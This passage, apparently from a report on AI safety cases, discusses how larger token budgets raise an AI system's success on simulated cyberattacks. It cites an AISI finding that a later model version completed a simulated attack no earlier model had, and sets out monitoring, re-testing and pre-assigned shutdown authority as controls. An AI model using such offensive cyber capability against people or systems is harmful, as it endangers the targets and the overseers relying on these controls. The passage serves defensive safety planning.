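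If the developer controls the token limit, a trigger can prevent the breach. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same number of points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so a gain of 25 points is about 5.4 points per doubling. In the invented case, the first doubling would raise the rate from 8 to 13.4 per cent, and the system would pass a new test with an upper bound of 18.9 per cent. The second would raise it to 18.8 per cent, and the system would fail because the upper bound would exceed the limit, although the true rate would still be below it. The developer should run both tests before it gives users the higher token limit.

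New versions need the same treatment even if the model keeps its name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can also cause a jump, for instance by publishing better scaffolding, and then a trigger works only if somebody notices. For new kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to monitor the wider threat and how people use the system, and to attach procedures to the safety case for revising it and for taking the system offline quickly. They also warn that harm may occur before monitoring can detect it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a system down. The developer should therefore decide in advance who can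 order a shutdown, and let that person act before the new test is complete.
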